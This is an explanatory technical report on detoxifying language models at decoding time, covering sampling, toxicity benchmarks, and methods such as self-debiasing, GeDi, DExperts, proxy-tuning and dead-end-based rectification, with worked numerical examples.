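# Detoxifying language models at decoding time without access to their internals

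## What does it mean to detoxify a model while it writes?

Decoding-time detoxification methods aim to make a language model produce less abusive text by changing how each word is picked, without changing the model itself. A language model such as GPT-2 or Llama takes the text so far and gives every possible next word a probability. A short program then picks one, and the process repeats. This picking is called decoding. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), treats decoding as separate from both training a model and wording its prompts.

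The methods covered here use two models. The large base model writes the text, and its weights stay fixed. A much smaller auxiliary model supplies a signal about which next words are likely to lead to toxic text, and the step that picks each next word uses that signal to make those words less likely.

### One step of writing

The unit of writing is the token, a word or part of a word. For the text so far, the base model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands of entries. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

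P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

The result is the next-token distribution. *DEXPERTS* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) uses the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" to illustrate the problem. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the vocabulary has only five tokens, with the invented logits below.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Probability with 2 taken off the logit of "her" |
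|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 3.0 | 46.3% | 62.2% | 50.6% | 10.5% |
| his | 2.5 | 28.1% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 46.8% |
| the | 2.0 | 17.0% | 0 | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| a | 1.0 | 6.3% | 0 | 0 | 10.5% |
| at | 0.0 | 2.3% | 0 | 0 | 3.8% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "her". It tends to give repetitive text, so most systems sample instead, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Plain sampling occasionally picks an absurd token, so two common rules exclude the least likely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when a few hold most of the probability. In the example, p = 0.9 keeps three tokens. Systems can also adjust the temperature, a number that divides all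 the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 would raise the probability of "her" from 46 to 66 percent.

The chosen token is then added to the text, and the whole step repeats. Ordinary sampling never removes a token once it has been added.

The last column of the table shows the simplest form of detoxification, in which one logit is lowered and the softmax spreads the lost probability over the other tokens. "Her" is an ordinary word, so a list of banned words would let it through. Liu and colleagues chose the opening because "her" can lead to violence against a woman, while "his" more often leads elsewhere. It is difficult to know which tokens to lower and by how much, because that depends on text the model has not yet written.

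Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's programming interface (API), which returns log probabilities rather than logits, if it returns numbers at all. A token's log probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token (3.77 in the example). Adding or subtracting an amount therefore has the same effect on log probabilities as on logits, so log probabilities, where available, can be used in place of logits.

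### Toxicity, and how harmless openings lead to it

Most of this research borrows its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a scoring service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service gives each text a score between 0 and 1. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) treats this score as the probability that the text is toxic, because Perspective's developers calibrated it that way, and uses 0.5 as the threshold. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity, identity attacks and sexually explicit language. It has known biases, and according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will stay in service only until 31 December 2026.

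The definition is mostly about manner, so a courteous falsehood or polite instructions for building a weapon should score low for toxicity. Some papers use the word more broadly. *DSCD* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, counts harmful answers in general as toxic. Results under the two meanings are not comparable, and work on steering next-token probabilities usually uses the narrower one.

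*GLaM* (2021), a Google paper on a large language model, defines toxic degeneration as the production of unintentionally toxic text. Gehman and colleagues looked for it in five models: GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, and two settings of CTRL, one for web text and one for Wikipedia. Even with no opening to continue, any of the five could be expected to produce at least one text with a toxicity score above 0.5 in 100 short texts. When the models continued non-toxic openings 25 times each, between 44 and 60 percent of the openings led to toxic text at least once, depending on the model.

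Some openings led every model tested to produce toxic text. Many of these openings were toxic themselves, but the non-toxic ones often contained an opening quotation mark or broke off partway through a stock phrase, such as "full of". This fits the explanation that a model trained on web text continues an opening as web text would. Gehman and colleagues found a good deal of offensive material in the text used to train GPT-2. They also tried setting the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero, but for GPT-2 this only reduced the share of non-toxic openings that led to toxic text from 48 to 43 percent.

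Newer models still do this, though further training helps a lot. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) gave toxic and non-toxic openings to seven small open models in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*. On non-toxic openings, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as originally trained had a "toxicity probability" of 20 and 22 percent, while the versions tuned to follow instructions had 2.6 and 4.7 percent. On toxic openings, the tuned versions still reached 63 and 79 percent. The paper defines this measure loosely, at one point as an average score, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing the models it tested.

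### The standard test

RealToxicityPrompts, the dataset that Gehman and colleagues released with their paper, is the usual test for detoxification. They took sentences from a large collection of web pages linked from Reddit, scored them for toxicity with Perspective, and kept 25,000 from each quarter of the scale between 0 and 1. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve tokens long on average, as the opening that a model has to continue. Roughly 22,000 of the 100,000 openings are toxic in themselves and 77,000 are not. They sampled evenly across the scale because a random sample would have contained very few toxic sentences, so toxic sentences are much more common in the dataset than online. Results on the full set are therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would meet toxic text.

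For each opening the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores them all. Two numbers summarise the outcome. If s(i, j) is the score of continuation j of opening i, and there are N openings, then

- average maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σ max s(i, j), where the maximum is over the 25 continuations of one opening and the sum is over the openings;
- toxicity probability = the share of openings for which that maximum is 0.5 or more.

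An opening with 24 continuations that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.8 adds 0.8 to the first average and counts as a complete failure in the second. Both measures depend on the worst of 25 attempts, so they are far higher than the risk in any single attempt. GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic openings was 0.48. If every opening carried the same risk and the attempts were independent, about 2.6 percent of continuations would be toxic. The real average is somewhat higher because openings differ in risk, but it may still be far below 48 percent. Because only the worst continuation counts, a method can also clean up 24 out of 25 without improving the second measure.

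Later papers mostly keep this procedure and vary the openings. Liu and colleagues drew a random 10,000 from the non-toxic openings. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, used the same 10,000 and added a "challenging" set that had reliably pushed earlier models into toxic text. The choice of openings affects scores greatly, so a score means little unless the reader knows which openings were used.

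### What a method needs from the model

Gehman and colleagues divide detoxification methods into those that train the model on more data and those that change only the decoding. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) divides them into three groups, which update the weights, control the decoding, or steer the model's internal states. For anyone working with a model that belongs to somebody else, it is more practical to sort methods by how much access to the model they need. This gives roughly five levels, from the most access to the least.

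1. Weights. Whoever holds the weights can change them, for instance by training the model further on non-toxic documents or on human preferences between answers.
2. Gradients or hidden states. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, on the way to its logits. Gradients show how a small change in those numbers would change some score. The weights can stay fixed at this level, but the user has to be running the model.
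3. The full next-token distribution, meaning a logit or log probability for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Only the top few log probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a study of how much training text an outsider can extract through an API, puts the usual limit at 20 tokens per step.
5. Text only. The user sends a prompt and gets words back.

The methods in this report work at the third and fourth levels. They need only the base model's probabilities and a way to choose the next token after adjusting them. DExperts, a method by Liu and colleagues, has run at both levels. With GPT-2, they had the whole distribution. With GPT-3, OpenAI's API gave them only the top 100 log probabilities, so they adjusted those and sampled from them alone. Losing the tail may matter less than one would expect, because top-k and top-p sampling discard most of it anyway. But if the list is very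 short, all its tokens may be risky, and the auxiliary model then has nothing better to promote.

Probabilities are also not quite enough, because the auxiliary model's scores have to line up with the base model's tokens, and different models split words differently. *UniDetox* (2025), which proposes a training-based alternative, criticizes token-level methods in general for needing a separate implementation for each tokenizer, the component that splits the text.

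Text-only methods can still act while the model writes. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (Raheem, 2026) addresses social bias, a related problem. In one scheme, the base model proposes a word and a second model scores it for fairness and fluency. If the fairness score is too low, the second model writes a short criticism and the base model tries again. This works through any API but requires extra calls. In a simpler scheme, the second model chooses the best of several candidate words. Raheem notes that getting these candidates takes almost no extra computation if they can be taken from the top of the next-token distribution. Using that distribution would move the scheme up to the fourth level.

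Saglam and Kalogerias's own method does not fit the list well. It makes small random changes to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and uses the resulting completions to estimate which direction of change lowers toxicity. It uses none of the model's logits or gradients, and they describe it as black-box. But an API that accepts only text can't take altered embeddings, so a method described as black-box in a paper's abstract may not run on a hosted model.

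### Three methods just outside the boundary

Acting during decoding and staying out of the model's interior are separate conditions, and three well-known methods meet only the first.

PPLM, introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), changes the hidden states that the model stores for earlier tokens and reuses to compute the next one. Before each token, PPLM uses the gradients of a small classifier to shift those states a few times, making the text more likely to have the wanted quality. The model then recomputes its logits. *UniDetox* therefore describes PPLM as part decoding control and part model editing.

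SASA, the method of Ko and colleagues, finds a toxic direction in the base model's own representations. They ran about two million labelled comments through the model and fitted a linear boundary between its representations of the toxic and non-toxic ones. At each step, SASA calculates which side of the boundary the text would fall on if each candidate token were added, and how far from the boundary it would be. It then shifts the logits in favour of the safer candidates. This is the same kind of adjustment as in the table above, but it is based on hidden states.

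DSCD, from Dong and colleagues, applies a model's final output step to earlier layers, which gives a next-token distribution for each one. It picks a "toxic" layer, where the hidden states for safe and unsafe text differ most, and a "safety" layer, whose distribution is furthest from the toxic layer's. It then contrasts the distributions from these two layers, and from a third layer that it associates with false statements, with the model's final distribution. This lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under the toxic layer's distribution but not under the safety layer's.

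## How can a small language model change a large model's next token?

The simplest way to steer a model through its next-token distribution is to forbid certain words. Later methods instead compare two probabilities for each candidate token, one from a source of toxic text and one from a source of ordinary or clean text. If the toxic source gives the token a higher probability, they make the model less likely to choose it. These methods differ mainly in where they get the two probabilities and how they combine them.

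### Lists of banned words

A word filter blocks any token that would complete a word or phrase on a list. As the example of "her" showed, it misses harm done with ordinary words. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, by Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), adds that these words can't be banned because a model needs them. Lists block subjects as well as insults. The 403-entry list they tested, which Raffel and colleagues had used earlier, includes "sex", "nudity" and "tied up".

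Filters lower toxicity scores, sometimes by a lot. On openings known to push models into toxic text, Schick and colleagues' filter cut GPT-2 XL's share of toxic continuations from 61 to 45 percent. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024), an earlier version of the paper on SASA, the hidden-state method described above, shows the drawback more clearly. Adding a word filter to SASA's strongest setting on Llama 2 cut the toxic rate from 45 to 8 percent but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a high value often means clumsy writing. Part of the reason may be that a filter blocks only the token that completes a banned word, so the model may already have written the first half of the word and has to continue with something else.

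### Asking for toxic text and steering away from it

Schick and colleagues first checked whether language models can recognise toxicity. They gave GPT-2 and Google's T5 a text followed by a question, such as whether it contained a threat, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The smallest GPT-2 matched Perspective's labels no better than chance. GPT-2 XL averaged 73 percent accuracy over six kinds of toxicity, and the largest T5 averaged 87 percent.

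Their method, self-debiasing, uses this ability while the model writes, with no training and no second model. At each step the base model runs once on the text so far, x, and once on the same text behind a sentence announcing that it contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Tokens that suit toxic text become more probable in the second run. For each token v, the method computes

Δ(v) = P(v | x) − P(v | toxic introduction, x).

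If Δ(v) is zero or positive, the method leaves the token's probability unchanged. If Δ(v) is negative, it multiplies the probability by exp(λΔ(v)), where λ sets the strength of the reduction. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. To handle several kinds of toxicity at once, it runs the model with a separate introduction for each kind and uses the lowest Δ for each token.

Schick and colleagues point out two problems with introducing the text as polite, for example as "not racist". Language models of the time handled negation badly, and the phrase "not racist" makes a text connected with racism more likely. People rarely describe a text that way unless it has something to do with racism.

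Because Δ is a difference between probabilities, the method mostly affects tokens that are already likely. Suppose the toxic introduction raises a rare slur from 0.1 to 1 percent. Despite this tenfold increase, Δ is only −0.009, and with λ = 10 the slur loses just 9 percent of its probability. An ordinary word that rises from 30 to 50 percent loses 86 percent. The method also has little effect when the text is already so toxic that the introduction doesn't change the token probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt ends partway through an abusive quotation, and GPT-2 XL continues it with the same repeated death threat whether or not self-debiasing is on.

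Later methods apply the idea to chat models. One of them, ROSE, contrasts the model's output under pairs of opposite prompts, according to Wang and colleagues. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight training-free methods on four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It found that methods that act on the output, among which it includes ROSE, modestly improved safety and usually did little harm to the models' usefulness.

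Self-debiasing takes a lot of compute because each introduction requires another run of the large model for every token. A small auxiliary model can supply the comparison with much less compute.

### GeDi: a small model that classifies every candidate token

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) use a class-conditional language model, which is trained on labelled texts with a code in front of each one. The code, "clean" or "toxic", changes which next tokens the model makes likely. They fine-tuned a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 this way and used it to steer a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2.

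At each step the small model runs once with each code. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text is clean if v comes next:

P(clean | x, v) = P(clean) P(x, v | clean) / [P(clean) P(x, v | clean) + P(toxic) P(x, v | toxic)].

P(x, v | clean) is the product of the probabilities that the small model, given the "clean" code, assigns to each token of the text so far and to v. P(clean) is the assumed share of clean texts, often one half. In the earlier example, suppose the opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" is equally likely under both codes. If "her" has a probability of 20 percent under the clean code and 50 percent under the toxic one, its clean score is 20 / (20 + 50), or 29 percent. If "his" has probabilities of 40 and 20 percent, its clean score is 67 percent.

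GeDi scores every possible next token with two runs per step. An ordinary classifier could produce the same kind of score, but it would have to run on the text once with each possible next token attached, or tens of thousands of times per step.

GeDi uses the scores to reweight the base model's distribution:

P_new(v | x) ∝ P(v | x) · P(clean | x, v)^ω.

An exponent ω above 1 makes the steering stronger. GeDi also removes the tokens with the lowest clean scores, but it keeps enough tokens to hold a set minimum of the total probability, and it keeps every token whose score is above a threshold. Krause and colleagues divide the log probabilities in the Bayes formula by the length of the text, which they found more robust when lengths vary. They also train the small model partly on classifying whole texts, because models trained only to predict tokens tend to be weaker classifiers.

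Comparing two codes also cancels much of the small model's bias toward the subject of its training data. A small model trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability under either code, so the excess cancels and leaves mostly the difference between the classes. Krause and colleagues found that a model trained on film reviews generally turned openings on other subjects into film reviews when it generated text directly, but they could use the same model to steer GPT-2 and control the tone of text on many other subjects.

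### DExperts: adding one model and subtracting another

DExperts leaves out the classification step and works on the logits. Liu and colleagues run three models on the same text: the base model, with logits z; an "expert" fine-tuned on clean text, with logits z⁺; and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic text, with logits z⁻. The new distribution is

P_new = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)).

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the same rule can be written as

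P_new(v | x) ∝ P(v | x) · (P⁺(v | x) / P⁻(v | x))^α.

The method multiplies each token's probability under the large model by the ratio of its probability under the expert to its probability under the anti-expert, raised to the power α. When α is 0, the large model's probabilities stay the same. Liu and colleagues chose α = 2 for detoxification after comparing toxicity and fluency at several values.

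Before combining the three models' predictions, the method cuts the vocabulary to the tokens that top-k or top-p sampling would keep for the base model alone. A token that makes no sense in context has a tiny probability under all three models, but the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be very large. Truncating first ensures that the small models can only reorder tokens that are already plausible under the base model.

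The table shows the method applied to the earlier five-token example, with α = 2. Top-p sampling at p = 0.95 keeps four of the five tokens. The figures for the two small models are invented.

| Next token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Ratio squared | After DExperts | Same, without truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 46.3% | 20% | 50% | 0.16 | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| his | 28.1% | 40% | 20% | 4.00 | 72.9% | 64.3% |
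| the | 17.0% | 24% | 20% | 1.44 | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| a | 6.3% | 10% | 8% | 1.56 | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| at | 2.3% | 6% | 2% | 9.00 | 0 | 11.9% |

"Her" falls from the most probable token to the least probable of the four that remain. With α = 1 it would have kept 18 percent. "The" loses a little even though the expert gives it more probability than the anti-expert does, because "his" gains so much more. Truncation comes first because without it, as the last column shows, "at" would rise from 2 to 12 percent due to two very small numbers.

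The ratio also makes DExperts steer more strongly than GeDi at the same exponent. With an exponent of 2, GeDi's scores for "his" and "her" would shift the odds between them by a factor of 5.4, while DExperts shifts them by a factor of 25. Users can set GeDi's exponent higher, so this alone doesn't make it the weaker method. Liu and colleagues found that combining the models' probabilities directly steered text better than using them to estimate classes, but they tested the released version of GeDi, which was trained differently.

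Liu and colleagues trained both small models on public comments that human annotators had rated for a competition run by Jigsaw. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators called it toxic, and as clean if none did. That gave about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million clean comments.

The expert's main use is to cancel whatever the anti-expert has learned about online comments in general, not to supply good writing. The two codes in GeDi do the same. When Liu and colleagues generated text with the expert alone, 46 percent of non-toxic openings led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts, compared with 52 percent for GPT-2.

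They also tried replacing the expert with the base model, which gives softmax((1 + α)z − αz⁻). This still removed more toxicity than the earlier methods they compared it with, but the text was less fluent and less varied. In the example above, "her" would fall only to 36 percent, because the base model's high probability for "her" now counts three times and offsets much of the anti-expert's reduction.

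To find out how much data the method needs, the researchers trained pairs of small models on sets ranging from about 41,000 tokens to 10 million. The smallest set held around 650 comments, less than half a percent of the toxic data, and training took about three minutes on one graphics processor. The models trained on it reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level, and more data reduced it further. The paper's summary mentions only the 650 toxic comments, but the expert in this test had also trained on a set of the same size. The result suggests that someone with an unusual definition of harmful language could train an anti-expert for it in an afternoon, though the test didn't cover subtler kinds of harm, which a few hundred examples may not convey as well.

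### Transferring other kinds of training

The formula is not specific to toxicity. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses it to transfer the effects of general training from a small model to a large one. The expert is the small model after training, and the anti-expert is the same model before training. With α = 1, the logits become z + (z⁺ − z⁻), which adds the change that training made to the small model's logits to those of the large model. The models need not belong to the same family, but they must share a vocabulary.

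In the main experiment, the difference between the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and its untuned version steered the untuned 70-billion-parameter model. This closed an average of 88 percent of the gap between the untuned large model and Meta's chat version of it across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. The average includes a weaker result in arithmetic, where the steered model scored 32 percent and the chat version 52 percent. In programming, steering a 13-billion-parameter model gave worse results than using the tuned 7-billion-parameter model alone.

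Proxy-tuning raised the probabilities of some tokens much more than others. In arithmetic problems, it raised those on the left-hand sides of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, about twice as much as those in the results. In answers to misleading questions, the tokens it raised most appeared in phrases like "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide". Liu, Han and colleagues take this as a sign that tuning changes reasoning and style more than knowledge.

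*CPT* (2024) criticises the procedure for training the small model alone to give good answers, when its logits are only one of three terms in a sum during decoding. The small model that works best alone is not necessarily the best one to add. The same objection applies to DExperts, whose expert and anti-expert also train without the base model.

### DetoxiGen and the cost of leaving out the expert

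Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, go back to toxicity with a method called DetoxiGen. It has no expert, only a "detoxifier" trained on the 160,000 or so toxic comments from the Jigsaw data, and it subtracts probabilities instead of logits:

P_new(v | x) = P(v | x) + α(P(v | x) − P⁻(v | x)).

The result can be negative or greater than 1, so the method clips it to between 0 and 1 and rescales. Like DExperts, it uses only the tokens that top-p sampling keeps. Niu and colleagues tried values of α from 1 to 9 and chose 5.

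With α = 5, a token's probability falls to zero once the detoxifier makes it 1.2 times as likely as the base model does. If the anti-expert in the table served as the detoxifier, "her" would have a probability of 28 percent and "his" 70 percent. The harmless "a" would disappear, because the anti-expert gives it 8 percent and the base model gives it 6.3 percent. Small differences in how often two models use a word can therefore remove a token, and this method has no expert to cancel them.

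This may explain why the detoxifier works best when it closely resembles the base model. Niu and colleagues build theirs from the base model itself, by learning 100 artificial tokens, vectors that make the model produce toxic text when placed in front of the input. When they instead used a detoxifier based on a model of a different size, toxicity was higher, though still well below that of the unsteered model. They suggest that distributions from the same underlying model are more compatible. But the version that works best needs access to the base model's internals, both to train the artificial tokens and to feed them in. Someone who can see only the probabilities would have to use a separate detoxifier.

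### How far ahead do these comparisons look?

A common criticism of all these methods is that they compare tokens only at the current step and ignore how the text might continue. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) describe an ideal method that would score each candidate token by the average chance that the finished text is acceptable, taken over every possible continuation and weighted by the base model's probability of writing it. This average can't be computed directly because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Weng and colleagues describe GeDi and DExperts as step-by-step approximations to it.

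None of the formulas above contains such a sum. But the probabilities that go into them may already contain some of its information, because the annotators rated whole comments. Suppose the expert and anti-expert had learned the clean and toxic comments of a single collection perfectly. Bayes' rule would then give

P⁺(v | x) / P⁻(v | x) = odds(clean | x, v) / odds(clean | x),

where the odds are the chance that the finished comment is clean divided by the chance that it is toxic. The ratio of 0.4 for "her" would mean that adding this word cuts the odds of a clean comment to 40 percent of what they were. GeDi's score, before the adjustment for length, would be the chance itself. In this ideal case both methods look all the way to the end of the comment, though neither has a separate step for doing so.

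Two theoretical papers extend the point beyond comments. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that any model that scores complete texts has an exact equivalent that writes one token at a time. In the equivalent model, each logit is the immediate reward for a token plus a term for the value of everything that could follow. A next-token model can therefore look ahead, provided it has learned those logits well. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive a similar result for models tuned on human preferences. If π* is the perfectly tuned model and π_ref the model it started from, then

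β log(π*(v | x) / π_ref(v | x)) = r(x, v) + V(x, v) − V(x).

Here r is the immediate reward, V is the value of what can still follow, and β sets how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. The left-hand side is the kind of log ratio that proxy-tuning adds to the base model. The match is inexact because the Llama 2 chat models also went through supervised training and no real training is perfect. The equation still helps explain why proxy-tuning raised the probability of tokens such as those in "I cannot", since the rest of a refusal usually follows them.

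So the criticism is too strong as a statement about what next-token probabilities can contain, but how much foresight small models actually learn is less certain. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments that looked for information about later tokens in models' hidden states. One could predict GPT-2's output four tokens ahead from some layers, while another found little such information in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the computation before a token also prepares for later ones, but in some tasks only for the next few. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out several future tokens before choosing the next one. These models did much better than ordinary ones at mazes and Sudoku. A wrong turn matters more in a maze than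 in casual prose, and a model can learn that a word often leads to abuse without planning ahead. Even so, these results give little reason to expect an anti-expert the size of GPT-2 to look far ahead.

Weng and colleagues' own method, TRACE, offers a more direct test. It estimates the sum over continuations with a much simpler model of the base model's text, and in their comparison it left less toxicity than GeDi or DExperts. But Weng and colleagues took the figures for those two methods from earlier work, in which unsteered GPT-2 produced toxic text for 52 percent of openings, compared with 25 percent in their own table. TRACE's proportional reduction is still larger, at roughly tenfold against fourfold, but it is measured from a different baseline.

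Even perfect small models would leave two problems. First, they describe how an online comment would continue, and the base model may continue the same words quite differently. Second, DExperts uses only the change in the odds of a clean ending, regardless of the starting odds. If a text has a 90 percent chance of ending clean, a token that multiplies the odds by 0.4 lowers that chance to 78 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the same token lowers it to 4 percent. DExperts penalises the token equally in both cases, although in the first the text would probably have been acceptable anyway.

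## What is a dead-end, and how does it limit each token's probability?

*Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (Cao, Fatemi and colleagues, 2023) proposes rectification, a method that uses the chance of a toxic ending, whereas DExperts uses only the change in the odds of one. For each candidate token, a small auxiliary model estimates how likely the finished text is to be toxic if the base model chooses that token. The higher the estimate, the lower the limit on the token's probability. For instance, a token with an 80 percent chance of leading to toxic text can have a probability of at most 20 percent.

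The rule comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from rewards and penalties. Mehdi Fatemi, one of the paper's authors, had already worked on it with other colleagues, first for exploration in games and similar tasks and then for intensive care. Some of its assumptions suit intensive care better than text generation.

### Dead-ends in exploration

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses an action in its current state and moves to a new one, sometimes receiving a reward. It starts out knowing nothing about the task, so it has to explore, often by trying actions at random. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies tasks in which such exploration works badly because there are many dead-ends. A dead-end is a state from which every course of action leads to a bad final state, though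 getting there may take some time. For example, a game character that has jumped off a high cliff is in a dead-end while it is still in the air, because no button the player presses can save it.

Dead-ends do the most damage when the reward is far away, a combination that Fatemi and colleagues call the bridge effect. Suppose a bridge takes twenty steps to cross, and at every step half the possible moves lead over the edge. An agent that moves at random will get across about once in a million attempts, so it rarely discovers the reward on the other side.

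They solved this by learning a separate value function, an estimate of future reward, for dead-ends only. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and the value function caps those probabilities in whatever policy the agent uses to explore. They tested the idea on several tasks, including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Because the caps work with any policy, they can also be applied to a language model that somebody else has trained.

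### The security condition

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) looked for dangerous treatments in the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers can't try treatments at random on such patients, and past records rarely vary enough to show which treatment would have been best. But the records may contain enough bad outcomes to show which treatments to avoid.

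The rule for avoiding them is called the security condition. For a patient in state s and a treatment a, let P(s, a) be the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end and F(s, a) the probability that it leads directly to death. Let π(s, a) be the probability that the policy chooses it. Then, for any λ between 0 and 1,

if P(s, a) + F(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ.

If a treatment has at least an 80 percent chance of leading to a dead-end or death, the policy should choose it at most 20 percent of the time.

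This rule is fairly lenient. A doctor who knew those odds and had a harmless alternative would never choose the treatment, but the rule allows it one time in five. The rule limits how much a policy can rely on a dangerous action, but it doesn't make bad outcomes as rare as possible. This leniency has some appeal for text, because a model that always chose the safest token would write monotonous prose.

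Nobody can apply the condition directly, because P and F are unknown. Fatemi and colleagues instead assign a reward of −1 for reaching a bad final state and 0 otherwise, without discounting later rewards. The total reward is then always −1 or 0, so its average is minus the probability of reaching a bad final state. Let Q*(s, a) be this average if the policy chooses a in state s and makes the best possible choices afterwards. Then 1 + Q*(s, a) is the greatest chance of a good outcome after a, which they call the "maximum hope of a positive outcome".

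The paper proves that

−Q*(s, a) = P(s, a) + F(s, a) + M(s, a),

where M(s, a) is the chance that the patient avoids both a dead-end and death at this step but dies later despite the best possible treatment. M can't be negative, so −Q* is at least P + F. A policy that keeps π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q*(s, a) therefore satisfies the security condition for every λ, and nobody needs to know P, F or λ to use it. If P + F is 0.6 and M is 0.15, for example, the condition allows a probability of up to 40 percent, and the limit from Q* is 25 percent.

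Fatemi and colleagues applied this to 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. The records gave each patient's condition in four-hour steps, with 25 possible combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network estimated the risk of death and another the chance of recovery. A day before death, the method raised red flags for more than 12 percent of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6 percent. Flags also tended to appear around the time the conditions of survivors and non-survivors began to diverge. But the researchers didn't test the method on data from another hospital, and records alone can't show that a different treatment would have saved a patient.

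In theory a dead-end has a value of exactly −1, but Fatemi and colleagues set the red-flag threshold at −0.25 because it gave few false positives and few false negatives with their imperfect estimates. A similar adjustable threshold is important in the language version.

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argue in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a single average is too optimistic. They estimate the distribution of outcomes and average only its worst part, which gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average. When the only possible outcomes are −1 and 0, however, the average of the worst tenth is −1 as soon as the true risk reaches 10 percent, so with perfect estimates their change would be a stricter limit based on the same probability. It may still help in practice, because learned estimates are uncertain.

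### Writing as a series of decisions

The same terms apply to a language model, with one important difference.

| | Intensive care | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| State | The patient's condition | The opening and all tokens so far |
| Action | A combination of fluids and drugs | The next token |
| Next state | Depends on how the patient responds | The same text with the token added |
| Final state | Discharge or death | The finished text |
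| Reward of −1 | Death | A toxic finished text |
| Policy | How doctors choose treatments | The next-token distribution |

Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, whereas a patient may respond to the same treatment in different ways. All the uncertainty about whether the finished text will be judged toxic therefore comes from the tokens the model has yet to draw and from the judgement itself, which is often uncertain because it depends on the reader and the wider context.

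A strict dead-end, where a bad ending is certain, would be rare under these conditions. Cao and colleagues therefore define a β-dead-end as a state from which a bad ending will happen with probability at least β. A text with a 90 percent chance of ending badly is a β-dead-end for β = 0.9 and for every smaller β. The security condition becomes

if P(s, a) + F(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − βλ.

P is the probability that the token leads to a β-dead-end, and F is the probability that it immediately ends the text in a way that is toxic with probability greater than β. When β = 1, this condition is the same as the one used in the medical setting.

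The formula is simpler for ordinary text because the next state is certain, so P + F is either 0 or 1. If adding the token produces a β-dead-end, the token's probability must be at most 1 − β. Otherwise, the condition sets no limit. The general form is useful when the next state is uncertain, as in a dialogue, where the other person's reply is unknown.

The first theorem in the paper is that π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q*(s, a) is again enough to satisfy the condition, for all λ and any β. The proof takes only a few lines. With probability P + F, the action leads to a β-dead-end or a toxic ending, and in either case the chance of a bad outcome is at least β. All other next states add zero or more to the total risk. So

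−Q*(s, a) ≥ β(P(s, a) + F(s, a)).

If P + F is at least λ, then −Q* is at least βλ, and 1 + Q* is at most 1 − βλ. A policy that keeps an action's probability at or below 1 + Q* therefore also keeps it at or below 1 − βλ. Suppose an action has an even chance of leading to a state with an 80 percent risk, so that λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8. Then Q* is at most −0.4, and the policy may give the action a probability of at most 60 percent.

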